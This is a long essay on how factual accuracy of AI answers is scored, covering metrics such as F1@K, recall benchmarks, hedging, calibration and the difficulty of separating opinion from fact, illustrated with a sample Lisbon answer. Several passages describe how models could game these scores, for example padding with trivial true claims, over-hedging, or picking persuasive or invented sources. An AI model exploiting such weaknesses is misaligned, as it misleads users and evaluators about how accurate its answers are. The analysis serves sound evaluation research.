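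with a score of zero if $S = 0$. The cap in $R_K$ means that supported facts beyond the first K earn no further recall. The last formula is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an answer can't make up for very low recall with perfect precision.

As long as $S$ is no greater than K, substituting $S/C$ and $S/K$ gives a simpler form:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{C + K}$$

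Three of the Lisbon answer's four claims are supported, so with K = 10 it scores 6/14 = 0.43. The single true sentence scores 2/11 = 0.18. It seems right that the Lisbon answer scores higher, but this order depends on the choice of K. The table below adds an imaginary answer with 40 claims, ten of them false.

| Answer | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One true sentence | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
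| Lisbon answer, 3 of 4 supported | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Long answer, 30 of 40 supported | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

Whoever runs the evaluation chooses K, which determines how many errors a longer answer may contain before a shorter one scores higher. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100 in its experiments and adds a request to every prompt for as many details and examples as possible. This is at least consistent, since the prompt asks for the length that the score rewards, but someone who asks a chatbot to describe Lisbon hasn't asked for a hundred facts.

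Rajendhran and colleagues instead set K to the median number of verifiable claims in the models' answers. This avoids picking K by hand, but makes it depend on which models are compared. If a few very wordy models join the comparison, K rises and a concise model's score falls, even though its answers haven't changed. Liu and colleagues object to using a single K for all prompts, because it makes answers to simple questions look too complete or answers to complex ones look too thin.

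A small change in the formula can also reward false claims. The recall that Rajendhran and colleagues print is $\min(C/K, 1)$, which counts every verifiable claim, whether or not the evidence supports it. With K = 10, the Lisbon answer then scores 0.52. Adding one more false claim would lower its precision to 3/5 but raise its recall to 5/10, increasing its score to 0.55. In SAFE's version, an extra false claim always lowers the score.

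Neither version guards against the kind of padding that Jiang and colleagues demonstrated. If the Lisbon answer gained six sentences such as "Lisbon has streets", its precision would rise from 75% to 90% and its F1@10 from 0.43 to 0.90. The recall term, meant to reward informative answers, increases the reward for padding.

### Recall against a list of facts

An alternative is to list what a good answer should contain and count how much of it appears. FactRBench, which Liu and colleagues published with VeriFact, does this for 1,096 prompts. For the 649 prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots, the reference facts come from the answers of four strong models, after VeriFact has removed every claim it could not support. For the other 447, taken from moderated question forums on Reddit, the facts come from popular human answers.

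Measuring recall as well as precision can reveal that an accurate answer is incomplete. For example, a user asked why English is not the official language of the United States, given that official documents are in English. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, replied that English is the most widely spoken language but that the country has no official one. Every claim passed, so precision was 100%, but the reply never addressed the "why", and its recall was 34%.

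Here are some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Precision, all prompts | Recall, model-written references | Recall, human-written references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 77.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.0 | 70.7 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.5 | 68.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.8 | 62.8 | 16.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 80.3 | 61.5 | 17.5 |

Recall drops from around 70% to around 15% when people, rather than models, write the references. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of human answers. If they are right, much of the recall in the middle column measures how closely a model resembles other models. They flag the first three models in the table, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because some of the reference facts came from those models' output. These four have the highest recall of the twelve models against the model-written references. Llama 3.1 405B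 drops from fourth place to ninth against the human-written ones.

FactRBench also leaves out the kind of prompt for which such a benchmark is most needed. Liu and colleagues removed "divergent" prompts, such as a request for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, because nobody could list everything that a legitimate answer might contain. They would probably have removed "Describe Lisbon" too. Anyone writing a reference list for it would have to decide whether a good description mentions the trams, fado or the rent in Alfama, and an answer could leave out all three and still be excellent.

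### Testing the metrics on corrupted answers

So far, the evidence that these scores work has come from agreement with people or with other metrics. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (2025), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues instead started with correct answers to 100 questions and had a language model introduce errors into each one in four steps, so they knew in advance which version should score lowest. In one answer about the Declaration of Independence, the day changes from July 4 to August 5, then the year changes from 1776 to 1781. Next, a federal holiday becomes "an unofficial event". In the last version, the colonies leave Spanish rule instead of British.

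They compared single verdicts, in which a model reads the whole answer and scores its accuracy, with methods that split the answer into claims. A perfect metric would fall steadily as the damage increased, giving a correlation of −1. The single verdicts had correlations of −0.62 to −0.74, and the claim-based methods did better, at −0.82 to −0.87. The type of model doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 when it judged whole answers and −0.83 when it split them into claims for a second, specialised model to check.

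This is good evidence that counting claims detects small factual changes more reliably than asking for an overall impression. But the test favoured the claim-based methods, because they could compare each damaged answer with the correct one. A prompt like "Describe Lisbon" has no single correct answer to compare against. The test also spreads the damage evenly over the four steps, which suits a metric that counts errors.

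The example about independence suggests why even a near-perfect correlation might not be enough. The question was "Who did the United States win its independence from?" The first three damaged versions contain wrong dates and other errors, but they still give the right answer, Britain. Only the last one gets it wrong, which is the error the person asking would care about. A score that falls by equal steps tracks the number of errors but gives that error no extra weight.

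### How bad an error is

Precision weights every false claim equally. If the Lisbon answer had placed the city in Spain instead of dating the earthquake twenty years too late, its score would have been no lower.

Evans and colleagues would give each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and then penalise serious falsehoods more than proportionally. One formula they suggest for the penalty is

$$(1 - \text{accuracy})^a$$

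where a larger $a$ puts more weight on claims that are far from the truth. Suppose the earthquake sentence gets an accuracy of 0.6, because it is right about everything but the year, and "Lisbon is in Spain" gets 0. With $a = 1$, three errors like the wrong year cost 1.2 points and outweigh the one about Spain, which costs 1. With $a = 3$, the three together cost 0.19 and the error about Spain still costs 1. The formula does what it should, but graders now have to agree on numbers like 0.6 as well as on what is true, and someone has to choose $a$.

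The penalty also measures how far a claim is from the truth, not how much harm it does. A slightly wrong dose in a medical answer could be dangerous, while a wrong closing time for a museum wastes a visitor's afternoon. Evans and colleagues decided against a standard based on harm because evaluators would have to trace what happened long after someone read the statement.

Changing how false claims are weighted doesn't help when an answer misleads using only true ones. A description of Lisbon that listed only its earthquake, its pickpockets and its rents could have perfect precision and still give the reader a badly distorted picture. Evans and colleagues exclude misleading true statements from their basic standard because such statements are so hard to define. They suggest that users ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether they would change their minds after a day of independent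 research. That could work well in a conversation with a model that answers such questions truthfully, but it is less useful to a grader who has to score one finished text.

### Negligent falsehoods

Some errors are also more excusable than others, and *Truthful AI* bases its main standard on this difference. The standard applies only to negligent falsehoods, the same kind that Hilton's 99.9% goal covers. It therefore requires separate findings that a statement was unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could have recognised this.

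To establish negligence, evaluators could put other AI systems in the same situation and compare their answers. Evans and colleagues imagine a sales system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have given a more accurate answer or answered "I don't know". Evaluators would deliberately ignore how capable the system being judged is, because otherwise a company could escape blame by deploying a weak model, or one that merely seems weak.

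Under this rule, the date in sentence 3 is a clear failure because any capable model could have recognised that 1775 is wrong. If the answer had repeated a figure that every reference work gave at the time and that a later study overturned, the claim would be false but not negligent, although ordinary precision would count it the same as the wrong date.

The rule would excuse a mistake that all the available systems make, because it relies on comparing them. Evans and colleagues recognise this and suggest that evaluators could train their own systems for comparison, at some expense. The standard also rises as models improve. This is intended, but it means the same text could pass one year and fail a few years later, so scores from different years would not be comparable.

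### Claims with a hedge

Suppose sentence 3 read "An earthquake destroyed most of the city, probably in 1775." A grader could mark the date false, accept it because of the "probably", or leave it out of the score. If the score is used in training, a model will learn something different from each choice.

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) score hedged claims separately from accuracy. Most of these hedges are admissions of ignorance, such as "I am not sure when this person was born". The researchers turn each hedged claim into a short question, put it to the same model, and count the hedge as justified if the model answers incorrectly.

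They trained two small models to hedge in this way. On LongFact questions, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's unhedged claims rose from 85.5% to 91.5%, and its average number of wrong claims fell from 7.45 to 2.36. But only 47.5% of its hedges were justified by the short-question test. On biographies, where it knew less, 70.9% were justified.

The separate score matters because accuracy alone would be easy to exploit. If the Lisbon answer said "I don't know" in place of the earthquake's year, its remaining verifiable claims would all pass and its accuracy would be 100%. That is better than a wrong year, but an answer made up mostly of such admissions would be useless. Yang and colleagues limited the share of hedged claims in their training data for this reason.

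Evans and colleagues focus mostly on hedges about questions that experts dispute. Saying flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment could count as negligent because it is overconfident, but the same view would pass if it came with a note that many people read the evidence differently. They admit that this might lead models to add caveats to everything, and they hope that users' annoyance will discourage it.

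When a model states its confidence as a percentage, graders can apply a stricter test, called calibration. About 75% of the claims that the model gives a 75% chance should turn out true. Graders could test "probably" the same way if they agreed on what percentage it stands for. They would need many such claims, though, because even a well-calibrated model can say "probably in 1775" when the year is wrong.

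### Error rates in published evaluations

Developers report on false statements in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and its only subsection covers performance in cases that users flagged. The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), keeps the same heading. Such cases help developers check whether a new model repeats failures that bothered people. They can't show what share of claims in ordinary answers is false, because they over-represent answers that drew complaints. They also miss errors that no reader noticed, which could easily include a wrong year in a description of Lisbon.

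Claim-level studies do give a share, but it varies enormously with the prompts and the checker, even for one model. For GPT-4o, the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues imply these rates of claims without support:

- 1.9% in descriptions of about 100 words of things such as the Hendra virus
- 9.5% in biographies of about 500 words
- 14.9% in answers to prompts from chatbot users
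- 19.3% in answers to questions from Reddit

GPT-4o is far behind current models, so these figures don't describe the models people use today. The tenfold range is still a reason to be wary of any headline error rate reported without its prompts and method.

The checker's own mistakes also matter more as models improve. Suppose a checker misjudges 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If 95% of a model's claims are true, the checker wrongly rejects 9.5% of all claims and rightly rejects 4.5%. It reports an error rate of 14%, nearly three times the real rate of 5%, and about two thirds of the claims it rejects are true.

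## Telling opinion from fact

Precision covers only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, so someone has to decide which claims those are. The methods described so far either drop the last three Lisbon sentences or count them as unsupported, and both approaches work only if a grader can recognise an opinion.

The usual test for a factual statement is whether objective evidence could prove it right or wrong. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, used this test in a 2018 survey, *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, and defined an opinion as a statement that reflects the values and beliefs of whoever makes it. "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" is factual by this test, and "Democracy is the greatest form of government" is an opinion.

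A factual statement is one that evidence can prove or disprove, so it can be false. Sentence 3 of the Lisbon answer is factual because historical records can disprove its date, 1775. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, give "2 + 2 = 22" as an example of a false statement of fact. In everyday speech "that's a fact" means "that's true", so a grader who hasn't been told the difference may label a false claim as opinion. If the scoring method then leaves out opinions, the one plain error in the Lisbon answer isn't counted, and the answer's precision rises from 75% to 100%.

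### Safe, ruined and beautiful

Sentence 5 ("It is safe to walk around at night") is partly measurable, for example by the number of night-time robberies per 100,000 residents. But a grader still has to decide how low that number must be for the city to count as safe. Once a grader picks a threshold, the sentence becomes factual and can be checked against the data, but a grader with a stricter threshold could reach the opposite verdict from the same data. Sentence 4 ("one of the oldest cities in Western Europe") also needs a cut-off, yet earlier sections treated it as verifiable. The difference between the two sentences is one of degree, and the best defence of treating them differently is probably that a cut-off for age has little to do with anyone's values, while an acceptable risk of robbery has a lot to do with them.

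The threshold matters less when the facts are extreme. One of Pew's factual statements was that ISIS "lost a significant portion of its territory" in 2017. Mettler and Mondak, who reused the statement, concede that "significant" is subjective and say they would now call the statement borderline. They kept it as factual because ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of that year, which almost anyone would call significant. Of the 129 people in their survey who sorted the other eleven statements correctly, only seven called this one an opinion.

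By the same reasoning, "It is safe to walk around at night" would be close to factual in a town with almost no crime, but an opinion in a city with a moderate amount. A grader may therefore have to look at the evidence before deciding whether evidence could settle the claim. This complicates methods that filter out opinions before searching for evidence.

Sentence 6 ("Tourism has ruined the Alfama district") contains at least three assertions. One is that Alfama has changed, which rents and resident numbers can show. Another is that tourism caused the change, which is harder to establish but still factual, since researchers could compare Alfama with similar districts that get fewer visitors. A third is that the change amounts to ruin, which a landlord and a former tenant could disagree about even if they agreed on every figure.

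A Pew Research Center survey that asked people to tell factual statements from opinions included two "borderline" statements. One was "Voter fraud across the U.S. has undermined the results of our elections". People can count cases of fraud but disagree about how many it takes to undermine a result. In Pew's *Q&A* about the survey, its director of journalism research, Amy Mitchell, explained that borderline statements rest partly on evidence but also express values or use language too vague to test. Predictions can be borderline too. Most respondents called both statements opinions.

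Sentence 7 ("the most beautiful capital in Europe") seems to be purely a matter of taste. A survey could show that more visitors call Lisbon beautiful than any other capital, but that would only confirm a claim about what visitors think.

### Objections from philosophy

In *The Fact/Opinion Distinction*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher John Corvino argues that the distinction is confused. Most people easily classify "There is beer in my refrigerator" as a fact, and "Wine tastes better than beer" and "Genocide is wrong" as opinions. When Corvino asks what rule they are using, they often can't give one.

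Corvino's explanation is that people confuse several contrasts. One is between what is so and what somebody believes. This can't sort statements, because every sincere statement expresses a belief, including "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal". Another is between subjective matters, which depend on minds, and objective ones, which don't. Under that contrast, "God created the earth" would no longer count as an opinion, because whether it happened doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The third is between describing the world and evaluating it. This doesn't explain why most people called "A Democrat will win the presidency in 2016" an opinion before the election, since that statement makes no value judgment.

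Pew's test relies on proof instead, and Corvino objects that what counts as proof depends on the audience. Some statements also fit neither of Pew's definitions. "An even number of people died in the Lisbon earthquake" is true or false regardless of anyone's values, so it isn't an opinion, but no surviving record could prove or disprove it, so it isn't a factual statement either.

Moral judgements are a more serious problem. Under Pew's test, "Genocide is wrong" counts as an opinion, as do judgements about wine. Some philosophers agree that moral beliefs are subjective, but many don't, and Corvino points to the strong intuition that genocide would be wrong even if nobody thought so. If that intuition is right, some value judgements are true, and the test separates claims by how people could confirm them, not by whether they can be true or false. If an answer describing Lisbon mentions the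 city's part in the slave trade and calls the trade a grave wrong, the usual test counts that as an opinion stated as fact, though few readers would want it softened to "some people consider it wrong".

Under Corvino's improved definitions, a statement of fact has objective content and good support from the available evidence, while an opinion has subjective content or lacks that support. These definitions work well for claims about God and elections, but they would not work for grading. The earthquake sentence would become an opinion, because its content is objective but the evidence is against it. The same would happen to every other false claim that the evidence contradicts, so a scoring method that leaves out opinions could never find an error.

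Corvino writes about debate, where "That's just your opinion" stops the conversation, and he would rather drop the distinction and ask people for their reasons. *Facts vs. Opinions* (2022), a paper about teaching ethics, also recommends dropping it, because students who think of moral claims as "just opinions" see no point in arguing about them. Hutchins and Kelley (2023), in *Fact and Opinion*, find the most common criteria for telling the two apart inadequate. Asking for reasons would work fairly well on sentence 6, where a grader could check whether the answer says anything about rents or residents. It would help less with sentence 7, because someone can find a city beautiful without an argument for it.

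Taste raises a puzzle of its own, which philosophers call faultless disagreement. Suppose Ana says that Lisbon is the most beautiful capital in Europe and Ben says that it is Prague. They contradict each other, so it seems that at least one of them must be wrong, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. There are several ways out, and each would have a grader do something different:

- Each of them is only reporting a personal taste. Both statements can then be true, but Ana and Ben no longer disagree, which is hard to believe of two people in the middle of an argument.
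- The statements are true or false only relative to somebody's standards of beauty. A grader would then have to decide whose standards to use.
- Beauty is objective after all, and one of them is wrong. Sentence 7 would then belong with the factual claims, even though nobody knows how to check it.
- Neither statement is the sort of thing that can be true. They express admiration, much as applause does, and a grader should leave them out of the accuracy score.

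Leaving sentence 7 out of the count fits the last view best, though a grader who holds another view could also leave it out because it can't be checked. The first view is especially awkward when a language model wrote the sentence, since it isn't clear that the model has any personal taste to report.

### Opinions that imply facts

American courts have had to deal with opinions that harm people by implying facts. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a high school wrestling coach sued over a newspaper column. The columnist had written that anyone who attended a certain meet "knows in his heart" that the coach lied at a later hearing. The newspaper argued that the Constitution protected the column because it was opinion.

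The U.S. Supreme Court declined to create a separate protection for opinion. Someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" still implies knowledge of facts that show Jones told an untruth. The Court relied instead on an earlier case, which requires a statement to be provable as false before anyone can be liable for it, at least when a news organisation is being sued over a matter of public concern. Calling a mayor a liar meets that requirement, but saying that the mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin doesn't. The claim about the coach met it because a court could compare the coach's testimony at the hearing with later testimony at a trial.

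The Court also protects exaggeration that no reasonable reader would take literally. In an earlier case, a newspaper reported that people at public meetings had called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail". The Court held that even a careless reader would have understood this as a complaint about hard bargaining, not an accusation of a crime.

This approach works better for the Lisbon answer than giving each sentence a single label. Sentence 3 would still give a false date if it began with "in my opinion". "In my opinion, tourism has ruined Alfama" implies that tourism has changed the district a lot. If rents and resident numbers had barely moved, a grader could mark that implied claim false without judging whether "ruined" is the right word. Sentence 7 implies almost nothing that anyone could check.

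It is hard to decide what a sentence implies. Sentence 5 might imply that Lisbon has less street crime than most capitals, or only that most people who go out at night get home without trouble, and these two claims could get different verdicts. Judges decide by asking what a reasonable reader would understand, after lawyers have argued both sides. No grader can give one sentence that much attention. Judges also have a reason to favour the speaker in doubtful cases, because the threat of a lawsuit can discourage public debate, but this reason does not apply to a grader scoring a description of a city.

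### How well people sort statements

People aren't very good at telling opinion from fact, even with clear-cut examples. In early 2018, Pew asked 5,035 US adults to sort five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements. Pew told them to call a statement factual whether or not they thought it was accurate, and an opinion whether or not they agreed with it. A majority sorted at least three of the five correctly in each set, but random guessing would do that half the time. Roughly a quarter got most or all of a set wrong. Among people who knew a lot about politics and followed it regularly, 36% got all five factual statements right, compared with 17% of those with low political awareness.

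Many respondents seem to have sorted statements by whether they agreed with them. Among Democrats, 89% called the statement about Obama's birthplace factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans (37% to 17%) to call factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy". When people mistook a factual statement for an opinion, they usually disagreed with it.

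All of Pew's factual statements were true. Mitchell says that including false ones would have made the survey too much like a knowledge quiz, but without them, someone who thought "factual" meant "true" could still score well. In 2019, Mettler and Mondak surveyed 2,500 Americans using Pew's ten clear-cut statements and two new ones, including the claim that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. That claim is factual and false, like the earthquake sentence, and only 26% of respondents called it factual. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought people who believe it are wrong but entitled to their opinion. Because the claim touches on religion, more people would probably classify a wrong earthquake date correctly, but a result this low is still worrying for anyone who relies on untrained graders.

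On average, respondents sorted 59.9% of the twelve statements correctly, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Of the respondents, 45.7% got six or fewer right, compared with about 61% if everyone had guessed.

Mettler and Mondak then divided performance into accuracy and two kinds of error. For someone who gets at least six statements right,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{12}$$

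so nine right and three wrong gives 50%, and anyone below six gets zero. They measured partisan error in the same way, by counting answers that favoured the respondent's own party. An answer did so if it treated the party's claims as facts or the other side's claims as opinions. Whatever remained was "unbiased error", which they think is mostly guesswork. The last column below shows what coin flips would produce on average.

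| Component | Respondents | Coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 26.9% | 11% |
| Partisan error | 28.5% | 11% |
| Unbiased error | 44.6% | 77% |

Accuracy rose modestly with education, cognitive ability, and knowledge of civics and current events, almost entirely because people guessed less. Partisan error hardly changed with these traits, but it grew with the strength of people's feelings about the two parties, more so among Republicans. This suggests that a company hiring better-educated labellers would get fewer random mistakes but about as many partisan ones.

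Some of the partisan error may be insincere. Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, suggest that when a survey only asks people to sort a statement as fact or opinion, some missort it to show whether they agree with it or think it is accurate. In four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel, they asked some respondents whether a statement was accurate, or whether they agreed with it, before asking them to sort it. They estimate that insincere answers had inflated the gap between political opponents by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel.

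The extra question didn't make people significantly more accurate. It helped with respondents who had known the right answer but given the wrong one to make a point. But others had been right only because the correct label suited their side, and they got it wrong when they answered sincerely. Asking labellers whether they agree with a claim before they classify it would take little effort and might reduce bias, but it wouldn't replace training.

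These surveys used contentious political statements. A description of Lisbon is mostly milder, but telling opinion from fact doesn't seem to be easy with milder material either. Gretchen Cheney reports that, in the 2018 round of the international PISA tests, an estimated 47% of 15-year-olds could tell facts from opinions in a task about a book review.

### Rules that disagree with each other

Trained annotators work from written rules, which can differ from Pew's test and from each other. One task in CheckThat!, a recurring contest for fact-checking software, is to label sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. The guidelines come from *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (Antici, Galassi and colleagues, 2023), which calls a sentence subjective if personal feelings, tastes or opinions influence its content. Signs of this include sarcasm,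 exhortations, insults, exaggeration that conveys the author's view, and speculation that draws a conclusion.

The guidelines also treat as objective some sentences that many people would call subjective. All quotations are objective, however heated, because the task concerns only the views of the article's author. A plain report of the author's own feelings, such as "The second I saw him, I felt a jolt of connection," is objective too. Antici and colleagues reason that nobody is a better source on an author's feelings than the author. They acknowledge that an influential earlier scheme, by Janyce Wiebe and colleagues, marked such reports as subjective. The guidelines do mark a sentence as subjective when it expresses the author's feelings about something else, as when an author calls it "a sad truth" that many villages in one region of Portugal are dying.

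Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) turned these rules into instructions for language models in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*. They classed speculation as subjective, including predictions and anything that implies uncertainty. They classed statements of emotion as objective if they reflect the writer's beliefs or sensations and nobody could fact-check them or put them more neutrally. But under Pew's test, a claim that nobody could check can't be factual.

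The table applies both approaches to sentence 7 and three invented sentences about Lisbon.

| Sentence | Pew's test | CheckThat! instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It is the most beautiful capital in Europe." | Opinion | Subjective |
| "The mayor said, 'It is the most beautiful capital in Europe.'" | Factual, since a recording could confirm it | Objective |
| "I felt at home the moment I arrived." | Unclear, since only the writer knows | Objective |
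| "Tourism will empty Alfama within ten years." | Borderline, as a prediction | Subjective |

Both sets of rules can be right because they serve different purposes. Antici and colleagues want to find sentences from which a program can extract information directly, and a quotation is good information about what somebody said. The rule about uncertainty would suit grading poorly, because "An earthquake destroyed most of the city, probably in 1775" might count as subjective, although the date is as easy to check as it would be without "probably".

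Agreeing on rules doesn't make annotators agree straight away, either. Seven annotators with backgrounds in linguistics or computing tried an early version of the guidelines on 270 sentences, and their agreement was 0.40 by Krippendorff's alpha. Antici and colleagues then tested whether seeing the rest of the article helped. The group that saw it agreed less (0.38) than the group that read each sentence alone (0.53). Discussion revealed that annotators had been more likely to call an ambiguous sentence subjective if its neighbours clearly were. A grader who reads the Lisbon answer in order might therefore be harsher on sentence 5 if it came after sentences 6 and 7.

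For the final set of 1,049 sentences, agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.51 when they worked separately and 0.83 after they discussed the doubtful cases. Annotators can therefore reach a shared label through discussion, but two new annotators might not choose the same one. A third person settled 89 sentences, of which 70 (79%) ended up labelled subjective, compared with 39% of the whole set. The disputes were mostly about sentences with some sign of opinion rather than plain reports.

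Models also need to be told which rules apply. Elbouanani and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to label English sentences as subjective or objective without explaining the contest's rules. It scored 0.54 on the contest's measure, an F1 score averaged over the two labels, where guessing gets about 0.5. Only 32% of the sentences it labelled subjective had that label in the data. Detailed instructions raised the score to 0.66, and six labelled examples raised it to 0.76. The low first score is weak evidence that the model couldn't recognise opinions, because the prompt didn't say that the contest treats quotations as objective.

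Sometimes the labels are wrong. None of the methods Elbouanani and colleagues first tried on the contest's Arabic sentences scored above 0.55, though a similar method had scored 0.84 on the 2023 Arabic data. When they read the sentences, they found a rousing call for solidarity with "the heroes of Jenin camp" labelled objective and an announcement of a World Cup broadcast labelled subjective. One of them, a native speaker, relabelled a small sample, and the score rose to 0.65.

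### Fact-checking claims worded as opinions

The wording of a claim also affects how well models check it. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) asked five models, without giving them any evidence, whether each of 61,514 claims in 30 languages was true or false. Professional fact-checkers had already judged the claims. GPT-3.5, by then an old model, was wrong about 41.2% of claims worded as facts and 21.3% of claims worded as opinions. The other four models were also less accurate on claims worded as facts, by 10 to 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims.

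Saju and colleagues classed a claim as an opinion if it sounded like a personal belief or evaluation, even if it could be fact-checked. They had already removed the claims they considered unverifiable, which by Pew's test should have left almost no opinions, but they classed 60% of the remaining claims as opinions. "I'm convinced the earthquake was in 1775" would presumably be an opinion in their data and a false factual statement in Pew's.

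They attribute this to the models relying more on cues such as tone and plausibility than on knowledge of the subject. Models may easily recognise opinionated claims as the kind that fact-checkers reject, but a neutrally worded false claim lacks that cue. In an analysis that accounted for language, the age of a claim and the fact-checkers' verdict, GPT-3.5's odds of making an error were still 2.7 times as high for claims worded as facts.

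GPT-3.5 also labelled which claims were opinions, so another possible explanation is that it tended to give that label to implausible claims, which would have been easy for it to reject. Saju and colleagues checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 48, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

All five models are well behind current ones, and a checker that searches for evidence has less need to rely on tone. If the pattern persists, though, it would affect the errors that matter most in a description of Lisbon, such as the wrong year in sentence 3, which is stated in the same flat tone as the correct country in sentence 1.

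## How graders treat opinion stated as fact

A grader who recognises sentence 7 of the Lisbon answer ("It is the most beautiful capital in Europe") as an opinion can ignore it, count it as an unsupported claim, take off points for its wording, or accept it as the way people normally describe cities. Each rule gives the answer a different score, so the choice of rule affects how a model trained on those scores will write.

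### Four rules for one sentence

The table leaves out sentences 5 and 6 and starts from three supported claims out of four. It also shows the score if the writer deletes sentence 7 or changes it to "Many visitors call it the most beautiful capital in Europe", which a search would easily confirm. The ten-point deduction is arbitrary.

| Rule for opinions | Sentence 7 as written | Sentence 7 deleted | "Many visitors call it..." |
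| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Count them as unsupported | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Deduct ten points for the wording | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Accept them as correct | 80% | 75% | 80% |

If graders ignore opinions, a writer can add any number of them without lowering the score. An answer that says "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" and then adds ten superlatives has perfect precision, because its only factual claim is correct. Counting opinions as unsupported claims prevents this, but excessive praise and invented dates then lower the score in the same way. Graders can avoid that problem by deducting for wording and reporting the deduction separately from accuracy, though a model trained on it may only learn to avoid the words that trigger it.

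Accepting opinions as correct rewards superlatives, since each one adds a "supported" claim. Leniency is still reasonable in some contexts. Few readers of a travel brochure take "the most beautiful capital in Europe" as a statement of fact, much as the U.S. Supreme Court thought that even a careless reader wouldn't take "blackmail" literally in a report about hard bargaining. A grader could reasonably accept the superlative in reply to "Write a brochure for Lisbon" and object to it in reply to "Describe Lisbon".

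The last column shows the most worrying result. Under every rule, attributing the opinion to "many visitors" scores higher than deleting it, because attribution replaces an opinion with an easy true claim about visitors.

### Rules given to labellers

Labellers for WebGPT, OpenAI's early web-browsing system, judged how well claims were supported and did no independent research. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues report in *WebGPT* that labellers read two answers along with the passages each one cited, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked each claim for relevance and level of support. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. In their overall verdict, labellers were to consider unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the core question.

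Under this procedure, sentence 7 would probably fail on its own, but it could pass if the answer quoted the same claim from a travel guide the labeller trusted. Another guide would support the same claim about Prague. Nakano and colleagues write that their procedure gives models an incentive to pick references that labellers will find convincing, even when those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. They expected more subjective questions to make this worse.

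They also used much shorter instructions when they compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. They asked new labellers to choose which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which was more useful overall, and to look up any claim that wasn't obvious. The instructions didn't cover opinions, so one labeller could treat sentence 7 as an accuracy problem while another treated it as a useful addition.

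TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, scores truthfulness and informativeness separately. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions. WebGPT almost always gave an answer. Its answers were truthful 75% of the time and both truthful and informative 54% of the time. If truthfulness were the only score, declining to comment would be the safest response to any question that invites an opinion. The informativeness score penalizes that response, but it doesn't settle whether a confident opinion is informative.

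*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave labellers a stricter rule. Its error checklist includes "scope" errors, where a response gives opinions "or otherwise act[s] as if it is a person". "I love Lisbon" clearly breaks this rule. Sentence 7 is also an opinion, but labellers seem more likely to miss it because it contains no "I". The rule could therefore penalise an opinion more often when it is openly stated as one. Labellers found scope errors in at most 2.5% of any model's outputs, which is unsurprising because the prompts asked for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

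### Attribution, hedging and omission

Wikipedia has faced the same problem for much longer, because thousands of volunteers with different opinions edit the same articles. Under its neutrality policy, editors should report who holds an opinion rather than state the opinion as fact. The attribution is a factual statement that a source can confirm. This applies even to near-universal moral views. An article may report that a named person described genocide as evil, but it shouldn't simply state that genocide is evil. Editors also shouldn't present uncontested facts as if they were somebody's opinion.

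Attribution works well when it is specific. From "Readers of a travel magazine voted Lisbon the most beautiful capital in Europe", a reader learns who judged and roughly how, and a grader could look up the vote. "Many visitors call it the most beautiful capital in Europe" is much less useful. It is probably also true of Paris, Rome, Prague and several other capitals, so it doesn't help a reader choose between them. Wikipedia's style guidance warns editors about phrases like "some people say" for this reason.

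Jiang and colleagues' filter against padding would catch some of this, because "many visitors find it beautiful" is nearly certain to be true of any European capital. The same claim gets a full point under ordinary precision scoring.

Training a model to name a specific source for every opinion may also lead it to invent one, such as a poll. An invented poll is worse than an unattributed opinion because it gives the reader a false reason to believe the opinion. Graders who apply the rule therefore need to check that the source exists.

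Hedging doesn't suit matters of taste. "Lisbon is perhaps the most beautiful capital in Europe" suggests there is a correct answer that the writer isn't sure of. The reader still doesn't learn whose judgement it is or what it is based on. Hedges are more useful for sentence 3, where there is a correct date, or for the causal part of sentence 6. "Tourism has probably contributed to higher rents in Alfama" gives the reader some idea of how strong the evidence is.

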